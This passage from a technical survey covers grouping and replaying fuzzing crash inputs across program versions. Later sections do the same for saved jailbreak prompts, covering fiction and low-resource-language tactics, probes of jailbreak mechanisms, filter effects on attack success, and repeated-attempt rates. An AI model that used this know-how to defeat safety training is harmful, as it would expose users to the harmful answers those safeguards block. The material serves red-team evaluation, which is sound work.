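A more direct way to test whether two crashes have the same cause is to see whether one fix stops both. Mu and colleagues used patches this way to identify duplicate reports. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) defines groups of duplicates exactly. Let P be the program and Tᵢ(P) the same program with a correct fix for bug i. The group for bug i contains the inputs that crash P but not Tᵢ(P), and every input in another group must still crash Tᵢ(P).

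The last condition rules out fixes that do too much. For example, a "fix" that made the program quit at startup would stop every crash and so put every bug in one group.

Testers usually want to group crashes before anyone has written a fix, so van Tonder and colleagues generate rough fixes. If a program crashes because a variable holds no valid address, their tool uses a debugger to find the variable and inserts a check that exits safely. For one such bug in the database SQLite, the developers' fix caught an error near its source. The generated fix caught the bad variable later, in another file, and stopped the crash without repairing the underlying mistake. The rough fixes still grouped crashes exactly as the real ones did for 19 of 21 bugs in six projects.

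The tool had templates only for invalid addresses of this kind and for buffer overflows. It also can't assign an input that triggers two bugs to a group, because fixing only one of them doesn't stop the program from crashing. Van Tonder and colleagues expect such inputs to be rare in fuzzing.

Automatic repair makes the method more practical because it produces patches while crashes are still arriving. *PatchIsland* (2026), a system that uses language models to repair bugs, reruns queued crashes whenever it generates a new patch and treats any crash the patch stops as a duplicate.

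People can disagree about the number of bugs even when they have the real fixes. Jiang and colleagues describe three vulnerability entries for a program that uses the font library FreeType, each with its own patch. Six similar functions had the same faulty check. The first patch partly repaired five of them. Ten days later, a second patch repaired the sixth function, and a third eventually completed the repair. Counting by patch gives three bugs, but Jiang and colleagues count one because the same condition caused all the crashes. With either count, a team needs inputs for all three patches to confirm the repair.

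### Grouping crashes by what the program did

Jiang and colleagues' tool, Igor, works without a fix for the bug. It relies on the idea that crashes from the same bug must share some program behaviour, even if the fuzzer has surrounded it with unrelated activity. To remove that activity, Igor alters each crashing input with a fuzzer that, unlike most, keeps versions that run less code, as long as they still crash in the same place.

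After about 15 minutes per input, Igor records the remaining path through the program as a graph. The nodes are short blocks of code, and the edges show which block ran after which. Repeating a loop adds nothing to the graph, so two crashes can match even if one repeated the loop many more times. Igor then groups crashes with similar graphs. The number of bugs isn't known in advance, so Igor tries different numbers of groups and chooses the one that gives the clearest separation.

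Jiang and colleagues tested Igor on ten programs with 39 known bugs, drawing on a collection of 254,000 crashing inputs. They had labelled the inputs by applying patches one at a time and watching which crashes stopped. Igor produced 48 groups and had the best F-measure in 90% of the experiments. Results for three of the programs show how much the scores varied:

| Program | Bugs | Igor's groups | F-measure, top frame | Five frames | All frames | Igor |
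|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiffcp | 5 | 6 | 80% | 74% | 68% | 99% |
| xmllint | 8 | 14 | 64% | 62% | 4% | 77% |
| pdftoppm | 3 | 2 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 80% |

Using all the frames did so badly on the xmllint sample because its eight bugs produced 901 different full stacks. Igor did much better but still produced six groups too many. In pdftoppm, it made the more dangerous mistake of merging two bugs that the top frame alone would have separated. The totals of 39 and 48 don't show this merger because extra groups elsewhere more than offset it.

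The method is also slow. At 15 minutes each, the 5,531 inputs left after sampling would take nearly 1,400 processor-hours. That is much less than the 58.7 processor-years of fuzzing that produced the crashes, but far more than hashing function names would take.

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) gets better results from information that is easier to collect. For each crash, it takes the full stack trace, a copy of the trace without the function arguments, and the sanitizer's report. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GPTrace scales the three lists to the same magnitude, adds them together and groups crashes whose totals are close. On more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, with 50 known causes, it grouped crashes more accurately than both conventional stack comparison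 and Igor.

Among groupings of similar quality, GPTrace selects the one with the fewest groups, to save people work. Herter and colleagues reason that if a bug is hidden because its crashes were grouped with another bug's, it will probably resurface in later fuzzing. This is reasonable if a team keeps fuzzing, but it is risky to rely on when using the groups to decide which inputs to delete.

Language models can also compare pairs of crashes directly to determine whether they are duplicates. In the system described in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), three models compare crashes with different locations, and the system marks a pair as duplicates if at least two models classify it that way. Crashes are first sorted by a signature that takes little compute, so the models have fewer pairs to compare.

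### Signatures from different versions

A signature that works well on one version can fail on the next. Suppose the image viewer's developers rename read_title to parse_title without fixing the bug. Crashes 1 and 2 now have a new signature, so a tool that compares signatures reports a new bug and stops reporting the old one. Splitting a function has a similar effect. If the developers move part of read_header into a new function that calls read_title, the new function is third in the stack and read_header drops to fourth.

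Inlining can do worse. Suppose a new compiler setting inlines both read_title and read_palette, and the tool doesn't recover the missing frames from debugging information. The top three frames are now:

| Frame | Crash 1 | Crash 2 | Crash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | copy_bytes | copy_bytes | copy_bytes |
| 2 | read_header | read_header | read_header |
| 3 | open_image | make_thumbnail | open_image |

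Although nobody has changed the source code, the three-frame signature now separates the two crashes that have the same cause and merges crash 1 with the unrelated crash 3.

Signatures that include line numbers are even more fragile, because adding or removing lines above the crash shifts the numbers. The "fuzzy stack hash", which the security researcher argp describes in *Paper notes*, leaves out the last digit of each line number to allow for this. If a developer adds five lines near the top of a file, a crash at line 121 moves to 126 and keeps its signature, but a crash at line 128 moves to 133 and gets a new one.

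Rerunning saved crashes on the same build and generating all their signatures there is a safer way to compare them. The team therefore needs to keep the inputs, the original traces and a note of the build. It can then regenerate the signatures whenever the code, the compiler or the grouping rules change. Keeping several inputs with different stacks for each group also gives some protection in case different bugs were grouped together by mistake earlier.

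### What counts as the same weakness in a model

People can sort saved adversarial prompts in several ways, but there is no agreed test of whether two prompts exploit the same weakness. A jailbroken model leaves no stack trace to compare, and its developer usually has no small fix to apply and remove to see which prompts it blocks.

Suppose a tester has saved three prompts. Prompt A places a request about fraud inside a piece of fiction. Prompt B uses almost the same fiction for a request about weapons. Prompt C also asks about weapons, but in a language the model handles poorly. Grouping by wording or tactic makes A and B duplicates, while grouping by harm category makes B and C duplicates. Either grouping could be wrong about why the prompts worked. The model might have answered A because it was poorly trained to refuse fraud requests, and B because of the fiction. Or all three might have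 worked because the fiction or the language made the request unlike those in the model's safety training.

Wording is the easiest thing to compare. Exact matching finds only identical prompts, so a tester would normally also use edit distance or embeddings to find near-copies. Either measure can merge A and B because the fiction they share makes up most of the text, even if the few words that differ are the ones that affected the model's response. Either can also separate a prompt from its translation. The kernel study's only false matches came from comparing the text of inputs.

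Labels for tactics and harms are easier for people to understand, but they describe the prompt's design or the answer's content, not why the model failed. They can also give very different counts of distinct failures. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set built by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Such a collection has 35 groups when sorted by method and 300 when sorted by request. A prompt that combines two tactics fits in two groups or in neither.

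Harm categories help send a failure to the right team, but one weakness in a model can allow harmful answers in many categories. People reporting the same kind of problem might also file it under different headings, according to child-safety organisations interviewed for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

A tester with access to a model's weights can compare the model's internal activity on two prompts. This gives more direct evidence of what happened inside the model, but the activity also reflects the prompt's topic, language and length, so two prompts may look similar for reasons unrelated to why they worked. The result can also depend on which layer the tester examines, and measurements from two separately trained models aren't directly comparable.

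The nearest equivalent to fix-based grouping is to retrain the model against some of the prompts and see which others stop working. If training on prompt A also stops prompt B, the two may have shared a weakness. However, retraining can easily violate van Tonder and colleagues' second condition, that a fix must not affect other bugs. If the model learns to refuse almost everything, every attack stops working and all the prompts are grouped together, as with the program that quits as soon as it starts. The tester therefore has to check that the retrained model still answers harmless requests and that some unrelated attacks still work.

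A prompt that works only on some tries can fail by chance and seem to have stopped working, even though the model hasn't changed. Retraining can also make duplicates look like separate failures, for example if the model learns to refuse one prompt's exact wording but not a close variant that exploits the same weakness.

### Evidence for several mechanisms

Much of this sorting would be unnecessary if all jailbreaks worked through one internal mechanism. Kirch and colleagues tested whether a predictor of jailbreak success trained on some attack methods would work on others. Their data set contains 10,800 attempts. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an automated judge labelled each response a success or failure.

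They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attack would succeed. Each probe used the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the training and test sets both included every attack method, the probes' accuracy exceeded 80% on three of the models and was at least 70% on the other two.

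For the harder test, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Mean accuracy was usually below 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. Accuracy often fell below the guessing baseline, which means that the pattern a probe had learned tended to predict the opposite outcome for the new method. All the methods used the same underlying requests, so unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the drop.

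Both simple linear probes and more flexible ones had trouble carrying over from some jailbreaks to others. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different mechanisms. They describe one model, Mistral, as not having had safety fine-tuning, and the probes carried over consistently better on it. One possible reason is that it had fewer learned refusals for different attacks to get around in different ways, but one model isn't enough evidence to establish this.

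A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The probes may have missed a shared mechanism, perhaps one that appears only once the model starts answering, and nine methods may be too few to learn it from. The models were also small. Still, the experiment gives testers reason to doubt that prompts from different methods are duplicates just because they led to the same kind of harm. It didn't compare prompts within a method, so it doesn't show whether those share a weakness.

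### Counting prompts without settling the question

Duplicates can distort a success rate even when the boundaries between weaknesses are unclear. Suppose a developer has saved 1,000 prompts that all worked on the old model. Of these, 910 are variants of one template, and the other 90 use nine unrelated tactics, with ten prompts for each. If the developer trains the next model to refuse the template and changes nothing else, the transfer rate (the share of saved prompts that still work) falls to 9%, even though nine of the ten tactics still work. Someone who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the new model was much safer in general.

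Neither figure is a count of weaknesses, so a tester should report both and state how the groups were made. The simplest way to let the tester regroup the collection later is to record each prompt's wording group, tactic, harm category and source in separate fields. Permanently labelling a prompt as a duplicate, or worse, deleting it, would commit the tester to one uncertain criterion.

For daily use, the tester might choose a few differently worded prompts from each combination of tactic and harm category and archive the rest, like the inputs pruned from a coverage corpus.

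### Reports that affect several providers

Duplicates are harder to manage when the same prompt works on models from different companies. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when their models might have the same vulnerability. A researcher who wants to warn every affected company often has to fill in several forms, which ranged from 7 to 53 fields and used categories that were hard to match between systems.

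Security researchers said that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood a shared system, and suggested matching them by meaning instead of exact text. That would catch paraphrases, but it has the same weakness as any comparison of wording. Organisations that coordinate software vulnerabilities asked for a field showing whether someone had already reported the flaw elsewhere, and how. This takes little effort and catches duplicates that the reporter knows about, but two people who find the same flaw independently would both leave the field blank.

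It was also unclear how to report a flaw shared by several models. Academic researchers asked whether they should select each affected model separately or show in some other way that the problem was common across providers. Developers wanted more detail about each case, including the model version and whether the user had reached the model through a website, the developer's programming interface or another company's product.

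FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a person send one machine-readable report to many developers, coordinators and databases. Each report can carry an identifier, so recipients could recognise copies of it. Because the system doesn't store reports centrally, recipients would have to work out for themselves whether separate reports describe the same failure.

A shared record could have one entry for the prompt and a separate result for each model, with the version, date, number of tries and criterion for success. If one provider stops the attack, maintainers should close only that provider's result, because the prompt may still work on other providers' models. Even if the prompt worked on two models, it may have worked for different reasons.

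## Replaying crash inputs on other versions of a program

A tester can run a saved crash input on any older or newer version of the program that accepts it. If the same bug causes a crash, the tester knows that version has the bug. If the program doesn't crash, either the version doesn't have the bug or it does and the input failed to trigger it. To measure how often inputs fail this way, researchers have to find out separately which versions contain the bug, and few have done this on a large scale.

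### Exploits replayed on 28,150 Java library versions

In *A Large-scale Empirical Study on the Generalizability of Disclosed Java Library Vulnerability Exploits*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) replayed 259 exploits for known vulnerabilities across versions of 128 Java libraries. Each exploit is a short program that calls the library and triggers the vulnerability, so it serves the same purpose as a crash reproducer. To find the vulnerable versions, two researchers spent two months tracing the faulty code through each library's history and inspecting the source of the releases. They found that 14,378 of the 28,150 versions were vulnerable.

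For each replay, the team kept the environment in which the exploit had first worked and changed only the library's version number. The exploits triggered the vulnerable behaviour on 11,931 of the 14,378 vulnerable versions, a recall of 83.0%. They also triggered it on 89 versions that did not have the vulnerability, so precision, the share of triggering versions that were vulnerable, was 99.3% (11,931 of 12,020). Recall averaged library by library was 79.9%, so a few libraries with very long release histories did not inflate the overall figure much.

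Those figures compare well with the recall and precision of the databases developers normally consult. Of the five databases Chen and colleagues checked, only Snyk's had higher recall (91.4%, with 90.9% precision). The replays still found 1,104 vulnerable versions that Snyk's database lacked. After the team reported its findings, the US National Vulnerability Database added 796 versions to its lists.

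A tester normally doesn't know in advance which versions are vulnerable and sees only the result of the replay. The study's counts show how much each result is worth:

| Result of the replay | Vulnerable versions | Other versions | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | 11,931 | 89 | 99% |
| Failed to build | 1,775 | 4,509 | 28% |
| Ran without firing | 672 | 9,174 | 7% |

(Elsewhere the paper splits the 2,447 misses into 1,769 build failures and 678 silent runs. Its introduction also mentions 5,538 unaffected versions with unexpected behaviour, but 4,509 of those are the build failures in the table, and the exploits fired on only 89.)

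A build failure gives almost no evidence about whether the library is safe, because the exploit never ran. A run in which the exploit has no visible effect is much stronger evidence, so a tester who records both as "did not reproduce" loses that difference.

Whether some of the 89 wrong firings count as wrong depends on the definition of "vulnerable". In 56 of them, the developers had fixed the vulnerability by adding a safeguard that users must switch on, such as a limit on how deeply data can be nested. The exploit called the library without the safeguard and still worked, as it would against anyone who upgraded without changing their own code. In the other 33, the exploit's check for success was out of date.

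### Why the Java exploits failed

Chen and colleagues then tried to adapt them by hand to all 2,447 versions on which the exploits had failed. For each version, two researchers compared its source code with that of the nearest version on which the exploit still worked, looking for the change that made it fail.

| Cause of the miss | Versions | Recovered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong environment | 164 | 154 |
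| Incompatible library version | 1,611 | 1,432 |
| Exploit ran but did not fire | 672 | 299 |
| Total | 2,447 | 1,885 |

Adding the recovered versions raises recall to (11,931 + 1,885) / 14,378, or 96.1%.

Most of the environment problems came from running the wrong version of Java, and the researchers could often find the right version in the error message. Incompatible libraries were also fairly easy to fix. In 1,067 cases, the developers had renamed or moved something the exploit used, and the researchers only had to find its name or location in the version being tested. For example, one exploit called a method named getErrorsCopy, which was named getErrors in an older version of the library. These repairs took 14 to 26 minutes on average, depending on the kind of change.

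The exploits that ran but appeared not to trigger the vulnerability took longer to fix, 37 to 55 minutes on average, and the researchers could not fix more than half of them. On 332 versions, the library rejected the exploit's input or lacked something the input relied on. On another 271, the library accepted the input, but its internal workings were different enough that the exploit did not trigger the vulnerability. On the last 69, the exploit did trigger the vulnerability, but its own check missed this, for example because it looked for one particular error message. Correcting the check recovered all 69.

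The inputs that the researchers could not adapt included ones generated by fuzzing. When a person writes an exploit, its parts usually correspond to something in the library's source, so a change in the source suggests what to edit. In a file produced by thousands of random alterations, it is often unclear which bytes matter. A fuzzing team that repairs its old reproducers by hand would therefore probably succeed somewhat less often than the Java results suggest.

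### Why estimates of carry-over differ

Five years earlier, in *Facilitating Vulnerability Assessment through PoC Migration*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replayed inputs for 30 vulnerabilities in six C and C++ programs on 470 other versions, 444 of which they confirmed by hand to be vulnerable. The unaltered inputs triggered the right bug on 350 of the 444 and failed on 94, or 21%, which is close to the 17% failure rate for Java. These results don't support the paper's own statement, citing a 2019 study, that an input that worked on one version could "barely be migrated" to others without adjustment.

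The failures were unevenly distributed, so an average transfer rate is a poor guide to how well a particular input will work on other versions. Sixteen of the 30 inputs worked on every vulnerable version, but one input for the image library libtiff worked on none of its 18. Libtiff accounted for 69 of the 94 failures.

Although the failure rates are similar, silence meant something quite different in the two studies. Dai and colleagues saw no crash on 97 versions, and 71 of those were vulnerable. Suppose a share v of the tested versions is vulnerable and a replay stays silent on a share m of those. If replays never fire on safe versions, the share of silent replays that come from vulnerable versions is

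v × m / (v × m + 1 − v).

In the Java study, 51% of versions were vulnerable (v), and the input triggered nothing on 17% of those (m), counting build failures as silent. The formula then gives about a 15% chance that a version is vulnerable even though the input triggers nothing. Dai and colleagues chose versions that never received the patch, so v was 94%. With m at 16%, the chance rises to 73%. When an input triggers nothing, a tester who has no reason to think anyone fixed the bug should therefore suspect the input first.

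*CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, confirmed 149 vulnerable versions of Python web software that four vulnerability databases had all left out. Unaltered exploits worked on only 22 of them, or 15%. That rate is probably lower than it would be across all vulnerable versions, because the study covered only releases older than the earliest one that any database listed. Such releases tend to differ more from the version the exploit was written for, and people may have left some of them off the lists because the published exploit did nothing there.

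One example is a flaw in Django, a web framework, that lets certain text slow a program severely. The published exploit had no effect on Django 4.0, because the branch of code it relied on did not exist yet. But a different input could still slow that version by reaching an older branch of the same routine that was slow in the same way.

### Migrating an input by following its old path

Dai and colleagues built VulScope, a tool that automatically adapts a crash input to other versions of a program. They assumed that a program reaches a bug by much the same route in neighbouring versions, so the tool alters the input until the new version follows the old route.

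In the toy parser from earlier, "HI!" caused a crash until the format changed and the second byte had to be "O". Suppose a separate function checks each byte. On the old version, "HI!" passes all three checks and crashes the program. On the new version, it fails the second check, so the third function never runs.

VulScope records which functions run on each version and arranges the calls in a tree, with each function below the one that called it. It then matches the two trees from the top down. Two calls match only if they involve the same function, their callers match, and they come from the same place in the caller's code. Developers rename, split and merge functions, so VulScope first compares the two versions' code to work out which functions correspond. In the evaluation, 86% of the pairs of traces contained functions that developers had split or merged.

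The unmatched calls are detours. VulScope sets aside those that no input could correct, such as a call to a function that the new version lacks. For each of the others, it finds the variable that sent the program the wrong way and traces that variable back to particular bytes of the input. In the toy example, this is the second byte. It alters those bytes at random, as a fuzzer would, and scores each result by

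matched calls / (calls in the old trace − calls that cannot happen on the new version).

If the old trace has 100 calls, ten of which are impossible on the new version, an input that matches 81 of the other 90 scores 0.9. The best-scoring input goes into the next round, and the rounds continue until an input triggers the bug or time runs out.

A crash at this point could still come from a different bug. When Dai and colleagues replayed the unaltered inputs, 23 of the 373 resulting crashes came from different bugs. Crash signatures can change between versions, so VulScope applies three other tests: the score must exceed 0.7, the faulty functions must correspond, and both crashes must be of the same type.

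VulScope adapted inputs for 71 of the 94 failed replays, all within an hour. AFL and AFLGo, a fuzzer that steers towards a chosen place in the code, each succeeded on 46 in eight hours. The old input's path was more useful than the bug's location alone. On some of the remaining versions, these two fuzzers reached the faulty code many times without triggering the bug, because only a few of the routes there set up the right conditions.

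Of the 23 versions that VulScope could not handle, nine had a new input format and 14 had a new check on the old route, so the input would have had to reach the bug another way. VulScope is badly suited to finding a different route because it tries to restore the old one. The three tests also rejected genuine matches on 12 versions of audiofile, an audio library whose developers had gradually moved it from C to C++. Overall, VulScope confirmed 409 of the 444 vulnerable versions, with no false alarms.

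### Migration with language models

VulScope changes only the input, so it can't help if the program that delivers the input calls a function that has since been renamed, or if the old version no longer builds. *Diffploit* (2026) addresses these failures in Java libraries. It compares how the exploit behaves on the working and failing versions, picks out the source changes that seem related to the error, and gives both to a language model. The model proposes a repair, and the system runs it and uses any new error in the next attempt. *Diffploit* reports success on 84.2% of 689 migration tasks.

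Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested general-purpose coding agents on the 127 Python versions where the unaltered exploit had failed. The best of 18 combinations of model and agent software, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 74, or 58.3%. A version of VulScope adapted for web software succeeded on 11. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents would probably do better. In the hardest cases, like the Django one, the exploit needed a new route to the same flaw, and no combination solved more than 37.9% of those.

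A person could easily make some of the agents' mistakes too. One agent tried to reach a flaw in Zope, another web framework, through a page that the older version didn't have. It tried several other pages, missed the vulnerable one, and concluded that the version was safe. Another agent adapted an exploit that should make a server use far too much memory, but it measured the client's memory instead of the server's, saw nothing unusual, and reported that the version was not vulnerable.

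The study also tested how much a saved exploit helps when it no longer works unmodified. When the researchers withheld the exploit and the description of its environment from one agent, but still supplied the security advisory, the patch and the source code, its successes fell from 64 to 19. They removed both items together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. Either way, a team should keep a reproducer that no longer triggers the crash, along with a record of the set-up in which it last worked.

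### Other programs that contain the same code

Developers often copy code, along with its bugs, from one project into another. A reproducer for the original program can then show whether the bug can still be triggered in the copy. In *OCTOPOCS*, Kwon, Woo and colleagues tested this on 15 pairs of programs with shared code, including one pair they built themselves.

A saved crash input may fail on another program that shares the buggy code, because the two programs may reach that code in different ways. OpenJPEG, an image library, had a bug that a malformed image could trigger, and the PDF viewer MuPDF used the same code. MuPDF's command-line tool accepts only PDF files, so it would not open the saved image. The OctoPoCs tool separates a crash input into the bytes that the shared code reads and the bytes that get the program to that code. It keeps the first part and replaces the second by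 analysing which conditions the new program's input must meet. For MuPDF, this produced a PDF containing the malformed image data.

In nine pairs, the bug could be triggered in the second program. In six of those, the original file would have worked without being rebuilt. In five pairs, the analysis showed that the bug could not be triggered. Two of these were patched versions that served as a check on the method. In the other three, the program passed only a few fixed values to the copied function, and the dangerous value was not among them. The tool failed on the last pair because of a fault in software it relied on.

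Three of the bugs were still present in the latest versions of the programs with the copied code. One was in Mozilla's image library mozjpeg, more than a year after the developers of libjpeg-turbo, the source of the copied code, had fixed it. All three were among the six that needed no rebuilding, so anyone who had run the public reproducers on these programs could have found them.

### Old reproducers and long-term kernels

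Many companies use long-term Linux kernels, which stay on an old version for years while maintainers copy important fixes into them from the current kernel. If a reproducer crashes a long-term kernel but no longer crashes the current one, someone has probably fixed the bug only in the current kernel. syzbot can then look for the commit that stopped the crash.

*Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that by September 2024, syzbot had found more than 100 commits that very likely fixed bugs still present in long-term kernels. More than 70% of these commits could not be applied to those kernels unchanged, although the conflicts were minimal. The method works only for bugs that have a reproducer. About 40% of bugs had one on most of the syzbot machines that the slides compare, but the figure was about 75% on a machine that restored the kernel to a clean snapshot before each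 test program. This suggests that many of the crashes without reproducers had depended on state left by earlier programs.

syzbot's developers were also working on replaying in the other direction, to test new patches. They would fuzz a kernel with the patch applied and run any reproducer on the same kernel without it. If only the patched kernel crashed, the patch had introduced the bug.

Running other people's reproducers can also be quicker than fuzzing from scratch. In October 2019, Dmitry Vyukov published syzbot's whole collection of reproducers so that other teams could use it as a test suite. This was simpler than continuously exchanging inputs through syz-hub. A week later, Kennedy (2019) wrote from Oracle in *syzkaller reproducers* that the collection was producing "a lot more crashes" than all the hours of running syzkaller on the same kernel and virtual machine. Kennedy gave no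 counts and asked why the collection produced more crashes.

One likely reason is that the collection condensed two years of fuzzing on many machines, far more than a single team would have done. Kennedy's kernel may also have lacked fixes that the current one had, and many of the crashes may have been duplicates. The message is still a good argument for trying a shared collection first, since running one takes only hours.

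In the *syzkaller reproducers* discussion (Vyukov, 2019), a developer who wanted to add the programs to an existing Linux test suite expected many of them not to work on older kernels. Vyukov agreed that they were "best effort" and might need particular kernel options. Each program also needed a clean directory, and a time limit because some never finish. The scripts supplied with the collection allowed about three seconds per program. syzkaller itself allows up to seven minutes, which is sometimes still too short. It needs three to four minutes to detect that a task has hung, so a three-second run would miss any bug of that kind.

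### Harnesses and builds age too

A saved crash input for a library usually runs through a fuzz target, or harness, which can deteriorate even though the input stays the same. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) followed 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz between 2016 and 2024. They measured how each harness's code coverage changed with time since its last update.

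On average, coverage and the rate at which the harnesses found bugs hardly changed. But about 5% of targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and the share grew after that. These figures leave out harnesses that stopped building. About 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

Partial build failures are harder to notice. At the end of 2022, the encryption library OpenSSL stopped building in the fuzzing set-up for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Some of curl's fuzz targets disappeared, but the others still built, so OSS-Fuzz did not report a failure. The problem lasted about a year, during which a reproducer that depended on one of the missing targets could not be run. A script that looped over the available targets would have finished without an error.

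Changes to the program can also make many saved inputs less useful at once. In open62541, a library for industrial communication, developers changed the main loop so that it stopped early after receiving a certain type of message. Many saved inputs contained such a message before the part that mattered, so much of the corpus no longer reached the code it had been saved for. In another project, a reworked harness behaved unpredictably and reported many inputs as empty, so the system deleted them from the seed corpus.

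Coverage figures can mislead. The corpus for one target in Sudo, a program that runs commands with another user's privileges, seemed to shrink from about 12,000 inputs to 21. Görz and colleagues traced drops of this kind to coverage runs that had exceeded their memory or time limit. OSS-Fuzz ignored these failures and reported the partial results as successes. In a project with 255 lines of code, coverage fell by 93% because the report had started to include 42,000 lines from other libraries.

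The researchers worked with Google to add warnings for failed measurements, missing targets, and coverage more than 5% below its highest level in the previous 30 days. At the end of July 2025, 105 of 1,957 targets had at least one warning. Thirty-seven of the warnings were for missing targets.

### What to check when a replay is silent

The first thing to do is run the input again on the version it used to crash, with the same machine and settings as the new test. If it is silent there too, the new version isn't the explanation. After that, there are five possibilities, roughly in order of how easy they are to check:

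1. The target was not built. The tester should confirm that the fuzz target exists in the new build and that it actually read the file.
2. The environment is wrong. The bug may need a particular sanitizer, compiler option, runtime version or command-line setting. One of the libtiff bugs that Dai and colleagues used appears only if the library is compiled with support for a certain image format. The time limit belongs here too, as does any check that looks for the failure in the wrong place.
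3. The crash is intermittent. The tester can estimate from the old version how often the input works and repeat the new test accordingly. An input that causes a crash one time in five has a 0.8¹⁴ chance, or about 4%, of staying silent 14 times in a row.
4. The input no longer reaches the bug. Comparing the functions that run on the two versions shows where the paths separate. If the new version turns away before the faulty code, the input needs migration.
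5. Someone fixed the bug. If the fix is known, the tester can remove it from a copy of the new version and replay the input. If the crash comes back, the fix was stopping it. If not, something else is blocking the input, and the replay can't confirm the fix.

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues applied the patch to Django 4.0 and saw the slowdown disappear, which confirmed that their adapted exploit used the same flaw. Even a confirmed fix covers only the route that the saved input takes, so a short fuzzing run from that input is worth doing to look for other routes.

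If none of the five can be confirmed, the result should be recorded as unknown. In a pilot study, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues counted versions that would not build as unaffected. They corrected this in the main study by putting those versions, 34 of the 297 examined, in a separate category. Together with the versions where the faulty code looked reachable but nobody could trigger it in time, 87 versions, or 29%, remained undecided.

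## Replaying saved adversarial prompts on a newer model

To replay a saved prompt, a tester sends the same text to the new model and reads the answer. A changed answer is hard to interpret because the cause may be the new model, a changed setting, a new filter, a judge's mistake or chance. The tester has to rule out the other causes before concluding much about the new model.

### Keeping the conditions the same

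The tester first needs the exact model version. For a hosted model, this means a dated snapshot, because the provider can switch a general name to a newer model. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) report sending the same test inputs to OpenAI's "gpt-3.5-turbo" every week in early 2024. On February 16, OpenAI switched that name to a newer snapshot, and accuracy on unaltered inputs fell noticeably on three of their five tasks and rose on another. A tester who replayed half a prompt collection under that name before the switch and half after it would have mixed results from two models.

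Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which makes results easier to repeat but shows only one of the answers users might get. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 40% of the time at ordinary settings could fail every time at temperature 0. A tester who wants to know what users will see should therefore use users' settings and record them with the system prompt and maximum response length. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) recommends a fixed harness for comparisons over time, because results depend on subtle choices in sampling, refusal detection and judging.

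Filters can have a larger effect than any of these settings. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with and without outside filters. A small filter called Prompt-Guard cut the average success rate of one popular handwritten template from 41% to zero. It only cut the rate for TAP, an automated method that revises its prompts based on the target's answers, from 64% to 59%. A tester who can't switch off such a filter should report the result as a property of the whole service.

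Testers should rerun saved prompts on both the old and new models, with the same number of tries on each, and compare the results. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each, each with a one in ten chance of working, and saves the 100 or so that work. If the tester replays those 100 once on the same model, only about ten will work again. If the tester replayed them only on a new model that was just as vulnerable, it would look as though the developer had fixed 90% of the failures. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the tester can at least have the current judge score the old responses again.

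Rerunning saved prompts on an unchanged model can also expose faults in the test itself. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) reran successful prompts from a competition, including some for FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model that they ran themselves. They expected all the FLAN-T5-XXL prompts to work again, but almost 10% failed. All the failures came from one challenge, where the software generated a new secret key for each run and some prompts revealed only some of the keys. If the model had been a commercial one, testers could easily have blamed these failures on an update.

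### How many times to run each prompt

If a prompt works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as before. For that chance to reach 95%, the tester needs k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) tries, rounded up.

| Chance of success per try | Chance that one run misses it | Runs for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 |
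| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

If a prompt works one time in ten (p = 0.1), a single run misses it 90% of the time, and the tester needs 29 runs to detect it reliably. If all 29 runs fail, the prompt probably works less than one time in ten, but it may still work occasionally.

The formula works only if each try is an independent sample, which requires a new conversation each time and a model that doesn't change during the test. The responses also need some randomness. At temperature 0, most of the 29 responses will be nearly identical, so the tester learns little more from them than from one.

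*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) suggests that about three responses per prompt reveal most of the harmful behaviour that sampling can show. The experiment used small models, simple rule-based judges and at most five responses per prompt. The measured success rate may have levelled off because the remaining prompts worked too rarely to show up in five tries. A prompt that works 10% of the time has only a 27% chance of working at least once in three runs, so three runs are a poor basis for retiring a saved prompt.

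*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) reports a longer series of repeated attempts. Topol sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small models, repeating each request word for word until it worked or had failed ten times. Phi-3 Mini gave a harmful answer to 52% of the requests, Llama 3.2 to 10% and Qwen 3 to 7%. Of the four requests that worked on Qwen 3, two first worked after the fifth try.

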